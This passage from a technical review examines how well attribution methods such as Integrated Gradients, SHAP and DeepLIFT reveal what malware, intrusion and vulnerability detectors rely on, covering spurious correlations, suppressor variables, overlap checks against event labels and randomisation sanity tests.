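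This evidence is somewhat stronger, because Warnecke and colleagues also replaced the most highly attributed instructions with ones that do nothing. They plotted the score against the number of instructions replaced and measured the area under the curve, so a smaller area means the score fell faster. The area was 0.499 for Integrated Gradients and 0.858 for plain gradients, so the network evidently depended on the instructions that Integrated Gradients highlighted. But members of a malware family often share code, and a network can recognise a family by any distinctive part of that code, malicious or not. To rule out a chance match, we would need to know how much of the shared code was malicious.

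### Analysts' criteria and opinions

Kalakoti, Bahşi and colleagues (2025) applied Integrated Gradients to an LSTM in *Evaluating Explainable AI for Deep Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection System Alert Classification*. Their data came from the security team at Tallinn University of Technology, which collected alerts from its intrusion detection system for 60 days in early 2022. People had labelled groups of similar alerts as important or irrelevant. The LSTM learned from 16,000 of these groups and classified 3,985 of another 4,000 correctly. It received the features of one group at a time, so Integrated Gradients assigned scores to those features rather than to events in a sequence.

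The team's analysts named five features that they use to judge alerts:

- which detection rule raised the alert
- how many times a day that rule matches
- how closely the alert group resembles others
- how common its rule is among comparable groups
- whether a clustering algorithm considers the group an outlier

Kalakoti and colleagues compared these features with the results of four attribution methods on 2,000 alert groups. The methods were Integrated Gradients, SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT. LIME fits a simple linear model to the LSTM's outputs on altered inputs, and DeepLIFT compares the activity inside the network on the actual input with its activity on a reference input.

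| Measure | Better if | LIME | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | higher | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.76 |
| Monotonicity | higher | 60% | 64% | 74% | 78% |
| Maximum sensitivity | lower | 0.362 | 0.025 | 0.177 | 0.001 |
| Complexity | lower | 3.03 | 2.47 | 2.17 | 2.26 |
| Analysts' features found in the top five | higher | 53% | 47% | 34% | 68% |
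| Share of attribution on analysts' features | higher | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The faithfulness correlation is high if replacing random sets of features with reference values changes the output most when those features have high attributions. Monotonicity measures whether the output rises steadily as the most important features are restored. Maximum sensitivity is the largest difference between the attributions of very similar alerts, and complexity measures how widely the attribution is spread over the features.

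DeepLIFT did best on every measure except complexity. Integrated Gradients gave the most concentrated attributions, but it had the lowest faithfulness correlation and agreed least with the analysts. On average, its top five features included 1.7 of the analysts' five. The description of the data suggests that the LSTM had about 42 input features, so a random top five would include about 0.6. Integrated Gradients therefore found nearly three times as many of the analysts' features as chance would, but still missed most of them. Kalakoti and colleagues describe the agreement between the methods and the analysts as strong, which fits DeepLIFT better than Integrated Gradients.

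The last row of the table is less reliable. DeepLIFT's average share of 0.78 has a standard deviation of 25.3, although a share should lie between 0 and 1. The formula keeps the signs of the attributions, so a total close to zero can produce a very large share. Even with 2,000 alert groups, the standard error of the average is about 0.57, far more than the differences between the methods. A rank-based test, which is less sensitive to extreme values, also favoured DeepLIFT.

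Kalakoti and colleagues do not state which reference input they used. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1, so an all-zero reference would set each feature to its smallest value. This matters because a small value can be a reason to raise the alarm. In one of their LIME explanations, a value of at most 0.01 for the rule's similarity counted towards "important". With an all-zero reference, Integrated Gradients would give that feature almost no attribution. DeepLIFT would have the same problem, so an all-zero reference could not explain why the two methods differed so much.

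The analysts' list was also the same for every alert, so an explanation could match it perfectly and still be wrong about why the LSTM flagged a particular alert. If the people who labelled the alerts used these criteria, agreement suggests that the LSTM learned how the team sorts alerts, but it does not show that the criteria identify attacks.

An LSTM that reads log events in order is closer to the detectors this check is meant for. In *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics for Interpretability, Trustworthiness, and Usability*, Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained one called DeepLog on logs from HDFS, a file system that spreads data over many machines. DeepLog reads ten events, predicts the next one, and flags the sequence as anomalous if an unexpected event follows. It reached an F1 of 0.94.

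Bhusal and colleagues applied seven attribution methods to one anomalous sequence. Plain gradients, gradient times input and DeepLIFT gave the highest attribution to the first event, in which a machine receives a block of data. Integrated Gradients, LIME and occlusion gave it to an event of type 10, in which a process that handles data packets terminates. Six of the ten events recorded an exception or an interruption, but none of these methods ranked any of them first.

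A security expert with more than ten years of experience reviewed the results. The expert thought that type 10 should have come first and that the receipt of a data block should not have been a top choice. This favours Integrated Gradients, but it is one person's opinion of one sequence. Three of the ten events were of type 10, so picking an event at random would have agreed with the expert 30% of the time.

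An eighth method, DeepAID, looks for the most similar normal sequence and reports the difference. It replaced an exception with the message "Verification succeeded". The exception was the eleventh event, which DeepLog had to predict, whereas the attribution methods scored only the ten events before it. Their results do not contradict DeepAID's, because they tried to explain what DeepLog had expected, while DeepAID identified the event that it had not.

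Experts can also disagree about what a detector ought to use. Warnecke and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to a small network they had trained to recognise malicious PDF files from 135 features. The leading signs of malware were two counts of JavaScript elements. They considered this sensible because malicious PDFs often contain JavaScript, which appeared in about 88% of the malicious files and 6% of the harmless ones. Bhusal and colleagues also applied Integrated Gradients to a small network they had trained for the same task on the same features, but the three leading features described the positions of images, and neither JavaScript count was in the top ten. An expert they interviewed said he or she would use only explanation methods that ranked the average image position first, and so would have rejected the explanations that Warnecke and colleagues found sensible.

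The two networks may have learned different things, since the researchers trained them separately and may have prepared the features differently. But the example shows how easily experts can agree with contradictory explanations.

### A vulnerability detector that could not see the numbers

VulDeePecker is a recurrent network for finding vulnerabilities in C and C++ source code. Its input is a snippet of 50 tokens (the names, numbers and symbols that make up the code). The software first replaces variable names and numbers in the snippet with placeholders such as VAR0 and INT0. Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt the system with 300 LSTM cells and used 39,757 snippets, 10,444 of them vulnerable. Their version classified 90.8% of the test snippets correctly and had an F1 of 0.82.

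They calculated Integrated Gradients with 256 steps and gave a vector of zeros only as an example of the reference input. Their main example is a code snippet that reserves space for 50 characters and then calls `memmove` to copy 100 characters into it. The extra characters overwrite the memory that follows, which is called a buffer overflow. An earlier call to `wmemset` only fills the source buffer with the letter C.

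The network correctly classified the snippet as vulnerable. Integrated Gradients attributed this mainly to `wmemset`, whereas LIME attributed it to `memmove` and scored `wmemset` as evidence *against* a vulnerability. LIME's explanation is more plausible because the overflow happens in the `memmove` call.

Warnecke and colleagues then replaced the most highly attributed tokens in many snippets with zero vectors and measured how fast the score fell. As before, a smaller area under the curve is better.

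| Method | Area under the curve for VulDeePecker |
|---|---|
| LIME | 0.571 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.574 |
| LRP | 0.625 |
| LEMNA | 0.764 |
| Plain gradients | 0.856 |
| SHAP | 0.869 |

On average, Integrated Gradients and LIME were equally good at finding tokens that affected the score. They could do this while choosing different tokens, since removing either set may change the network's score. The result doesn't justify preferring LIME's explanation of this snippet just because it points to the right function.

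A programmer would spot the overflow by comparing the 50 characters of available space with the 100 characters copied. The network cannot have done this, because both numbers appear as INT0 in the tokens that Warnecke and colleagues print. The limit of 50 tokens also cut off most of the line that reserves the space, leaving little more than the placeholder for its size. So the network must have relied on something else, perhaps a pattern of function calls common among the vulnerable snippets.

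Warnecke and colleagues also noticed that the attributions highlighted many semicolons, brackets and equality signs. They took this as a sign that VulDeePecker had overfitted, meaning that it had learned peculiarities of its training data. They may be right, but they don't report how often this happened, and such symbols are common in code. They make up 21 of the 50 tokens in the example, so a method that chose ten tokens at random would pick about four of them. The numbers missing from the input are better evidence of a problem than the highlighted punctuation, and anyone could have noticed they were missing by reading the input, without calculating an attribution.

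In their later study of machine learning in security, Arp and colleagues also analysed a vulnerability detector and found signs of notable spurious correlations in its data. All four researchers who wrote the 2019 study also worked on the later one, so this finding does not independently confirm the earlier suspicions about such systems.

The later study also found spurious correlations in six of the 30 security papers it reviewed. Two reviewers rated each paper, and a third helped to settle disputes. The reviewers' ratings agreed well even before discussion, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement. The true number of affected papers could be higher than six, because reviewers chose the milder rating when they could not decide between "present" and "partly present". They also had a category for unclear cases, which they often used when a paper did not try to explain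 its model's decisions.

### Attribution by region of a program file

Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, turned the usual comparison around. Instead of asking whether attribution fell on malicious behaviour, they measured how much fell on parts of a Windows program that should not matter:

- **The DOS header** is a leftover from an older operating system, which Windows keeps for compatibility.
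- **Slack bytes** are unused space that the compiler leaves between the sections of a file.
- **The overlay** consists of extra bytes after the last section.

They compared these regions with the compiled code, which contains the program's instructions. Their files were 30 malware samples from each of seven families and 210 harmless programs from a fresh installation of Windows 11. They examined two existing convolutional networks, MalConv and BBDNN, that read a program's raw bytes. The reference input was an empty file, represented by a special padding value, and they used 50 steps.

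For each region $R$, they calculated the share of the squared attributions:

$$\text{share}_R = \frac{\sum_{i \in R} \mathrm{IG}_i^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i^2}$$

The table shows the averages. The last row is the remainder, which includes the other headers and sections.

| Region | MalConv: malware | MalConv: harmless | BBDNN: malware | BBDNN: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled code | 51.1% | 53.9% | 55.3% | 48.0% |
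| Slack bytes | 9.1% | 25.7% | 11.2% | 40.8% |
| DOS header | 7.1% | 4.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Overlay | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 32.7% | 15.5% | 30.8% | 8.9% |

In both networks, the compiled code received the largest share of attribution, but the slack bytes also received a large share, especially in harmless programs. Perasso and colleagues suggest that the networks may give too much weight to unused space. To compare networks, they subtract the shares of the three irrelevant regions from the share of the code. Based on the figures in the table, the result for BBDNN is 0.41 on malware but only 0.05 on harmless programs, so an average over both would hide this difference.

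Squaring the attributions makes these shares hard to compare with the ones in the previous section. Suppose one region contains a single byte with an attribution of 0.5 and another contains five bytes with 0.1 each. Each region has half of the total attribution, but the first has 83% of the squared attribution. A region with a few sharp peaks therefore looks more important than one with the same total spread over many bytes. Squaring also discards the signs, so we cannot tell whether the slack bytes in a harmless program made it look harmless or malicious.

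The shares also take no account of a region's length, as Perasso and colleagues acknowledge. If compiled code made up 80% of a file, a share of 51% would be less than an even spread would give. The DOS header's share, by contrast, is much larger than its length would predict. If attribution were spread evenly over the maximum of 1 MB that MalConv reads, even a 256-byte header would get only 0.02%. The header's share for malware was 7.1%, about 290 times as much.

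This result could mean that MalConv relies on the DOS header to identify malware, or it could come from using an empty file as the reference input. A program has a DOS header and an empty file does not, so the header could raise the score relative to an empty file even if it did nothing to separate malware from harmless programs. Using harmless programs as references would help to distinguish these explanations, because they have DOS headers too.

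The zero attributions for the overlay are also weak evidence that the networks would ignore it, because they often could not have received it. The overlay comes at the end of a file, most of the files were longer than 1 MB, and BBDNN reads only the first 100 KB.

The harmless files all came from one Windows installation, and programs from one company may have unusual slack bytes because they share the same tools. This could make the slack bytes look more important in this test than they would be for harmless programs in general. It cannot have created a shortcut in training, because the networks had trained on a different collection. Perasso and colleagues also don't report how many of the 420 files the networks classified correctly, so the averages may mix explanations of correct and incorrect predictions.

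### When researchers changed the data

A suspicious attribution is more convincing if the detector performs worse once the suspected shortcut is removed. Arp and colleagues ran such a test with Android malware. Researchers often collect harmless apps from Google Play and malware from other sources. In the AndroZoo collection, for example, about 80% of apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of apps flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese app markets.

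Two datasets contained the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play. The first also contained 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, and the second contained 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. A simple linear classifier, trained on each dataset with the features of DREBIN, an established malware detector, caught 96.4% of the malware (its recall) on the first dataset and 84.6% on the second. With the features of another detector, recall fell from 88.3% to 73.4%.

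The address play.google.com was one of the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless. The classifier seems to have partly learned where an app came from. The drop in recall supports this, although part of the drop may be because malware that gets into Google Play is harder to recognise. DREBIN's accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps in the data were harmless.

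Gwak, Wakodikar and colleagues, in *Debugging Malware Classification Models Based on Event Logs with Explainable AI*, found two faults of this kind in their event logs. They counted how often each type of Windows event occurred while a program ran and gave the counts to a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. They explained its decisions with TreeSHAP, a fast way to calculate SHAP values for trees. Their data are similar to an attack detector's, although they used neither Integrated Gradients nor a recurrent network.

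Their second dataset contained 148 harmless and 148 malicious scripts. The random forest classified them with 100% accuracy, and TreeSHAP attributed most of this to four types of file operation. Harmless scripts, for instance, requested extended file attributes 78.9 times on average, and malicious scripts only 1.5 times. Gwak and colleagues suspected that the difference came from the computers rather than the scripts. When they ran both kinds of script in the same environment, the averages were 4.4 for harmless scripts and 6.4 for malicious ones. They then collected the logs again on several machines, and accuracy fell to 85%.

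This result is more useful than a list of plausible features. The attributions suggested a specific fault, and when the researchers corrected it, the detector's performance fell as expected. The ranking alone could have misled an expert. Programs normally request file attributes, but an expert might still have found a reason why malware would do so less often.

The explanations also pointed to possible labelling errors. The random forest had classified one script as harmless although its source had labelled it malicious, and the script only printed a sentence on the screen. Another misclassified script deleted the computer's event logs, which both attackers and administrators do. Gwak and colleagues removed such scripts from the training data. Removing them from test data would be a mistake, because only the cases that are easy to classify would remain. Arp and colleagues warn against removing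 uncertain examples from a test set.

In the first dataset, which contained 700 malicious and 699 harmless Windows programs, the random forest was again 100% accurate. TreeSHAP showed that the model relied on file and registry events. The harmless programs had no recorded events of either kind, which is hardly possible for programs such as Microsoft Word. The logging software could not keep up, so new events had overwritten older ones before it could save them. Gwak and colleagues improved the logging and recorded the harmless programs again.

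Accuracy was still 99.6% afterwards, using only 11 of the 71 event types. But they had run the malware in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, and the harmless programs on ordinary computers. They describe re-recording only the harmless programs, so this difference probably remained. They excluded obvious traces of it, such as disk names, but a similar difference between environments had affected the event counts in the scripts. Some of the 99.6% accuracy may therefore still come from recognising the virtual machine.

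## What a high or a low overlap shows

An analyst who concludes from a high overlap that a detector works as intended is making an argument with two premises:

1. The attributions are faithful, so they correctly describe what the classifier's output depends on.
2. Most of the attribution falls on the malicious events.
3. Therefore, the classifier relies on what makes those events malicious.

Bento and colleagues reason similarly about their fraud detector. They consider its reliability validated because experts agreed with the events and features that TimeSHAP ranked highest. But even if both premises are true, they establish only that the output depends on something in the records of the malicious events, which also contain details unrelated to the attack. A low overlap is just as hard to interpret, since a detector may need harmless events to recognise an attack correctly.

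### A shortcut inside the malicious events

Suppose the red team ran every simulated attack from one test account, rt-test, which nobody else used. In the Lopez session, events 5 and 7 would carry that name instead of m.lopez and admin. A classifier that reads only the account name could separate the training sessions perfectly. Faithful attributions would put the whole 0.90 on events 5 and 7, giving an overlap of 100%, higher than the 83% of classifier A, which responds mainly to the password copying. But the account-name classifier would miss an intruder who used M. Lopez's account, and it would raise an alarm whenever the red team checked its e-mail from rt-test.

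Comparing the malicious events with context events of the same type and position would not reveal the problem, because those context events have other account names and so would get no attribution.

Attributions for separate fields would reveal a classifier that relies only on the account name. Its output doesn't depend on the machine or the action, so Integrated Gradients gives those fields exactly zero and the account name all of the attribution. The analyst still has to know how the red team worked, because an account name can also be a legitimate clue, for instance if it belongs to an employee who left the company last year. DeepContext has no separate fields, so an analyst would have to trace the attributions back to individual words.

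Nadeem and colleagues found a real shortcut of this kind in CTU-13, a public dataset with about 65 million harmless network flows (records of single connections) and 1.5 million malicious ones. They trained a gradient boosting machine, which combines many decision trees, to classify one flow at a time. Each input was a single event, so the overlap for a malicious flow would be 100% whatever the model had learned. SHAP values for each field showed that the model relied heavily on the destination port, the source port and the start time.

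Operating systems usually assign source ports arbitrarily, but CTU-13 contains only a small set of port numbers from the virtual machines used to collect it, and these happened to indicate malicious traffic. The start time was the actual date and time, so the model had partly learned when the attacks took place. Nadeem and colleagues took a harmless flow that the model had classified as malicious with 65% probability and moved its start time back by four weeks. The model then classified it as harmless with 94% probability.

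When Nadeem and colleagues retrained the model without the start time and source port, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes) fell from 86.4% to 74.4%. The balanced accuracy of a single decision tree fell from 83.6% to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They regard the retrained models as an improvement because the higher figures would not have held outside CTU-13. That's reasonable, but the retrained models were still trained on the same dataset, so we don't know how well even the lower figures would carry over to another network.

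### Harmless events that correct for noise

Suppose a malicious event records 5 units of data leaving a file server. An intruder stole 3 of them, and the other 2 belong to a routine backup. A context event records the backup alone, at 2 units. The size of the backup varies from day to day but doesn't depend on whether there is an attack. A good detector can subtract one record from the other:

$$F = x_{\text{mal}} - x_{\text{con}} = 5 - 2 = 3$$

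The score equals the amount stolen. With a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the malicious event 5 and the context event −2. The malicious event therefore has 5/7 of the absolute attribution, or 71%, and all of the positive attribution. If the backup had been 9 units, the score would still be 3, but the malicious event's share of the absolute attribution would fall to 12/21, or 57%. An analyst could take the remaining 43% as a sign of a shortcut, although the size of the backup alone carries no information about the label.

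Counting only positive attributions solves the problem with this reference, but not with every reference. Suppose the reference is a typical harmless session in which both events record a backup of 4 units. In the original session, the malicious event now gets an attribution of 5 − 4 = 1 and the context event gets −(2 − 4) = 2. The malicious share of the positive attribution is therefore one third, although the detector and the session haven't changed. The context event gets the larger attribution because a smaller backup than usual makes the 5 units more suspicious.

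Statisticians call an input like the context event a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes suppressors as inputs that are not associated with the label but are related to an input that is. One of its examples is a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may need a patient's age to judge whether a reading is unusual.

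Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a problem with the same structure as the backup example. The label $z$ is either 1 or −1, and the model receives two inputs, where $\eta$ is noise:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Only $x_1$ contains information about the label, but a model with weights of 1 and −1 removes the noise and recovers $z$ exactly. Wilming and colleagues then let the noise in the two inputs be only partly correlated and show that the best possible classifier still gives the suppressor a nonzero weight. With Integrated Gradients, the suppressor therefore gets a nonzero attribution unless it equals its reference value. SHAP and LIME have the same problem. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found that many popular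 methods perform poorly on such data.

Wilming and colleagues point out that a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in $x_1$ and 1 in $x_2$, with a correlation of 0.8, the suppressor's weight is 2.4 times as large. That ratio applies to plain gradients, but Integrated Gradients attributions also depend on how much each input varies. With the average input as the baseline, the suppressor's typical attribution is about three quarters of the informative input's. In this model it can approach the informative input's but never exceed it.

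In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Haufe and colleagues conclude that popular attribution methods can't reliably diagnose faults in models or data. They argue that a method for this purpose needs the "statistical association property", meaning that a nonzero attribution always indicates an association between that input and the label. Integrated Gradients lacks this property, so a model may be correct even if the method highlights an input that an expert considers irrelevant. Removing the highlighted input doesn't show whether it is associated with the label either, because predictions also get worse without a suppressor, an input that has no association with the label but helps the model cancel noise in other inputs.

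This doesn't make the attributions unfaithful. The output does depend on the context event, since the score changes if an analyst edits only that event. But if the real backup grows, both records grow and the score stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar example to question what it means for a model to "use" an input. A context event with a high attribution therefore isn't necessarily a shortcut. It can still be a weakness, because an intruder who could add 3 units to the backup record alone would lower the score to zero.

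Negative attributions are also easy to misread. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. In their model, the glucose level is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate intake, $Y$ is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and $U$ is noise with a standard deviation of 10. In the model, 15% of patients have diabetes. By Bayes' rule, a glucose level of 135 means a 66% probability of diabetes if the intake was 60, but less than 0.1% if it was 110, because the breakfast then explains the high reading. Shapley values accordingly give a high intake a negative score, as if a large breakfast protected against diabetes. Similarly, a negative attribution for the backup doesn't mean that sessions with large backups are safer.

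As a remedy, Martin and Haufe propose calculating how the label depends on one input when the other inputs are set by intervention rather than observed. The breakfast then gets no importance. The calculation requires a causal diagram of the data, which few analysts could draw for every event in a network.

A simpler way to tell suppressors from shortcuts is to compare attack sessions with harmless ones. The backup has the same average size in both, whereas the virus scan from the first section accompanies nearly all the attacks and few harmless sessions. Wilming and colleagues find that methods that use such statistics, including one based on the covariance between each input and the model's output, assign the suppressor exactly zero importance. Correlations between inputs can also be removed before training. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) compares several ways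 of doing this on the two-input problem and finds that only partial regression removes the suppressor's influence. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear problem, and they don't expect real suppressors to be completely unrelated to the label.

### Order, redundancy and selection

Examining each event on its own fails when only a combination of events is informative. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with a label that is the product of two independent inputs. If each input is equally likely to be 1 or −1, neither reveals anything about the label alone, but together they determine it. (With the values of 0 and 1 printed in the paper, each input would be informative by itself.)

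Some attacks can be recognised only from the order of harmless-looking events. A customer who forgets a password may reset it and then log on from a new phone. The reverse order is more suspicious, because an intruder may be locking the customer out. If the event labels mark both events in the suspicious order as malicious, a detector can have an overlap of 100% whether it depends on that order or responds to the two events in either order. In the second case, it would also flag the customer who forgot the password.

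The labels are less clear in such cases. An annotator might mark only the reset as malicious, since the log-on was harmless until the reset followed. A detector that had learned the correct pattern could then have an overlap of only about 50%. Jacovi and Goldberg note that explanations which score each part of an input rest on the assumption that the parts contribute independently. They don't endorse this assumption, and it is false when the order matters.

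Redundant evidence causes a different problem. Suppose that either the password copying, $x_1$, or the virus scan, $x_2$, is enough to raise an alarm:

$$F = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$$

When a session contains both the virus scan and the password copying, the score is 1, and Integrated Gradients gives each event 0.5. The overlap is 50%, but the detector can recognise this attack without the scan, because removing either event alone leaves the score at 1. The detector has learned a useful sign of the attack, the password copying, and a shortcut, the scan. It would work on attacks without a virus scan, but it would also raise an alarm for every harmless session with one.

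Two malicious events can also be redundant. If password copying and the administrator's log-on always occur together in the training data, the detector may learn only one of them. This would lower precision among the top events but not the malicious share of the attribution.

Analysts can also get a misleadingly high overlap by running the check only on correctly detected attacks. For example, a detector might raise 360 alarms in a month. Sixty are for real attacks, which it detects from the password copying, and 300 are for harmless sessions with an unusual backup program. The overlap for the 60 attacks could be 100%, even though the backup program caused 83% of the alarms.

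Nadeem and colleagues avoided this by explaining 20 false alarms and 20 missed attacks as well as 100 correct predictions. In one missed attack, port 3389 strongly lowered the malicious score. Windows uses this port for remote desktop connections, and attackers often target it, so an analyst would expect it to raise the score. But in CTU-13, most of the machines that used it were harmless. Explaining only correctly detected attacks might not have revealed the port's effect.

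One of their explanations of a false alarm is less convincing. They attribute the alarm to a connection state and a number of bytes sent, both of which occur almost exclusively in malicious flows. But according to their own SHAP values, the number of bytes lowered the malicious score by 0.18, so it can't have helped cause the alarm in the way they suggest.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and unseen labels

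Jacovi and Goldberg have a more basic objection to comparing attributions with human labels. They argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful, because someone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. We also need to explain wrong predictions, not just correct ones. If a detector raises an alarm because of the virus scan, a faithful explanation should highlight the scan, even if an analyst doesn't expect it.

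Jacovi and Goldberg show how useful an unfaithful explanation can appear by imagining a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when the highlighted words looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting would contain no information about how the model reached its prediction. The follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), calls the pursuit of plausible explanations an ethical issue, because an explanation can persuade people whether or not the model was right.

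These arguments are strong when a researcher uses labels to evaluate an attribution method, but the check uses labels to evaluate a classifier. Poerner and colleagues used the subjects of verbs to evaluate attribution methods, while *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes a similar test of the language model itself. When "has" follows "A report about the Impressionists", its attributions should point to "report", the verb's subject. If the attributions are faithful, a high score on "Impressionists" indicates a fault in the model rather than in the attribution method.

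One reply to Jacovi and Goldberg, specific to event labels, is that the classifier never received these labels, so it could not have learned to match them directly. If it relied on a shortcut in the context events, faithful attributions would fall on those events and lower the overlap. A high overlap is therefore some evidence against such a shortcut.

How much evidence it provides depends on the alternatives. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 40% chance that a detector relies on the attack itself, a 40% chance that it relies on a shortcut in the context events, and a 20% chance that it relies on a shortcut inside the malicious events, such as the test account. Faithful attributions would give a high overlap in 80% of cases if the detector relied on anything in the malicious events, but in only 10% of cases if it relied on the context. After observing a high overlap, the analyst should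 revise the probabilities as follows:

- **The attack itself:** from 40% to 62%.
- **A shortcut in the context events:** from 40% to 8%.
- **A shortcut inside the malicious events:** from 20% to 31%.

The high overlap nearly rules out that the classifier relies on a shortcut in the context, but reliance on the attack itself is still exactly twice as likely as reliance on a shortcut like the test account. The table shows the same reasoning for other possible explanations.

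| Hypothesis | Overlap to expect | Does a high overlap make it less likely? |
|---|---|---|
| The detector relies on a shortcut in the context events | Low | Yes |
| The detector relies on the length of the session | Near chance | Yes |
| The detector relies on a shortcut inside the malicious events | High | No |
| The detector responds to the malicious events but ignores their order | High | No |
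| The detector uses a shortcut only in false alarms | High, if the check covers only detected attacks | No |
| The attributions favour conspicuous events, whatever the detector learned | High, if the malicious events are conspicuous | No |

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, found evidence for the last hypothesis in images. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs and added a translucent watermark to some of the pictures. For one group of networks, the watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, which made it a useful shortcut. For another group, it appeared on half of each, so it was uninformative. The first group used the shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class.

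Clark and colleagues compared the attributions inside the watermarked area with the average for the whole picture. For Integrated Gradients, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 70% of the variation in this measure across both groups. Whether the watermark had been a shortcut or uninformative during training explained only 2%. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it even more attribution. When the researchers reversed the colour encoding, so that bright pixels had low values, the watermark in both groups got less attribution than the same area without it. This fits the formula for Integrated Gradients, which multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from its reference.

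The uninformative watermark may have acted as a suppressor in some networks, but this can't explain the result for the networks trained without it. Images also differ from event sequences, and Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions. But malicious events are often unusual, and if their embeddings lie far from the reference, the events could receive high attribution for the same reason.

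A high overlap is much weaker evidence if the attributions may merely follow conspicuous events. Suppose there is a 50% chance that they do, and that they would then give a high overlap in 80% of cases whatever the detector relied on. A high overlap would then lower the probability of a shortcut in the context from 40% to 27%, rather than to 8%. It would also raise the probability that the attributions merely follow conspicuous events from 50% to 61%, because faithful attributions would sometimes have exposed a shortcut by giving a low overlap. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to be faithful in every case and propose asking whether it is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input. Whether Integrated Gradients is faithful enough for this check has to be tested without using the event labels.

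## How reliably attribution reveals what a model uses

To test attributions without event labels, researchers need to know in advance what the model relies on. They can arrange this by erasing what a network has learned or by planting a shortcut in its training data. The best-known of these experiments date from 2018 to 2022 and used images, so they are only indirect evidence about event sequences.

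A test also needs a definition of faithfulness that an attribution can fail to meet. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls attributions faithful if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes within a stated tolerance, and if training prepared the model for those changes. Suppose the change is replacing the password copying in the Lopez session and the tolerance is 0.05. Classifier A's attribution of 0.50 would then be faithful only if the replacement lowered the score by 0.45 to 0.55. According to the paper, gradient methods fail the prediction condition because sensitivity to tiny changes doesn't predict the effects of larger ones. Methods that blank out inputs fail the training condition because the model never trained on such inputs. Integrated Gradients could have both problems, since it adds up gradients at points that don't correspond to real sessions.

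### Networks with random weights

If attributions describe what a network has learned, they should change when random numbers replace its weights. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. They randomised its weights in 17 stages, starting with the layers nearest the output, and compared the attributions after each stage with the originals. They also tested smaller networks that recognised handwritten digits and clothing.

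Adebayo and colleagues tested whether attributions changed when they randomised a network's weights from the top layers down. For Integrated Gradients, the result depended on whether they kept the signs of the attributions. When they ignored the signs, the pixels kept much of their original ranking, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several stages of randomisation. When they kept the signs, the rank correlation with the original attributions fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Plain gradients passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, produced nearly the same picture whatever the weights were.

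In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images. Their Integrated Gradients attributions often had different signs from those of normally trained networks, but the digit was still clearly visible. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such a picture for a legitimate explanation.

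In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the attribution of input $i$ is $w_i\Delta_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the input's difference from its reference value. (The paper prints half this product, which would violate completeness.) Randomising the weights leaves $\Delta_i$ unchanged, so inputs far from their reference values still tend to get large attributions. If the reference is a black image, the black background around a white digit gets exactly zero attribution in any network.

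The same could happen with events. Suppose the embeddings of the two malicious events in a ten-event session are three times as far from the reference as those of the other eight. A linear model with random weights would put about 40% of the absolute attribution on the malicious events on average, twice the 20% expected by chance. The signs of the attributions would help expose this, because across many random models the malicious events would lower the score as often as they raised it. The overlap should therefore be compared with that of the control models described earlier, which apply both of these randomisation tests to a detector.

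The 2018 results may be too pessimistic for event data, though. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome of a randomisation test depends on the task. Using images with more than one object, it trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The attributions highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from those of a random network. Even guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. One likely reason the task matters is that a picture of a single bird contains little else for a network to respond to, so trained and random networks produce similar maps. A session with many events is more like the images with several objects.

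### Planted backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut in a bird and dog classifier's training images by placing every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo forest. When shown the backgrounds without animals, the trained network predicted the matching animal for 97% of them, so it had clearly learned the shortcut.

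One study used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for two identical images, to compare maps from 15 attribution methods with an ideal map that put all attribution on the background. Across 190 pictures, Integrated Gradients had the highest score, 0.70, while random noise scored almost zero. Random noise is a weak baseline, however. A map with equal attribution on every pixel would also match the ideal map wherever there was background.

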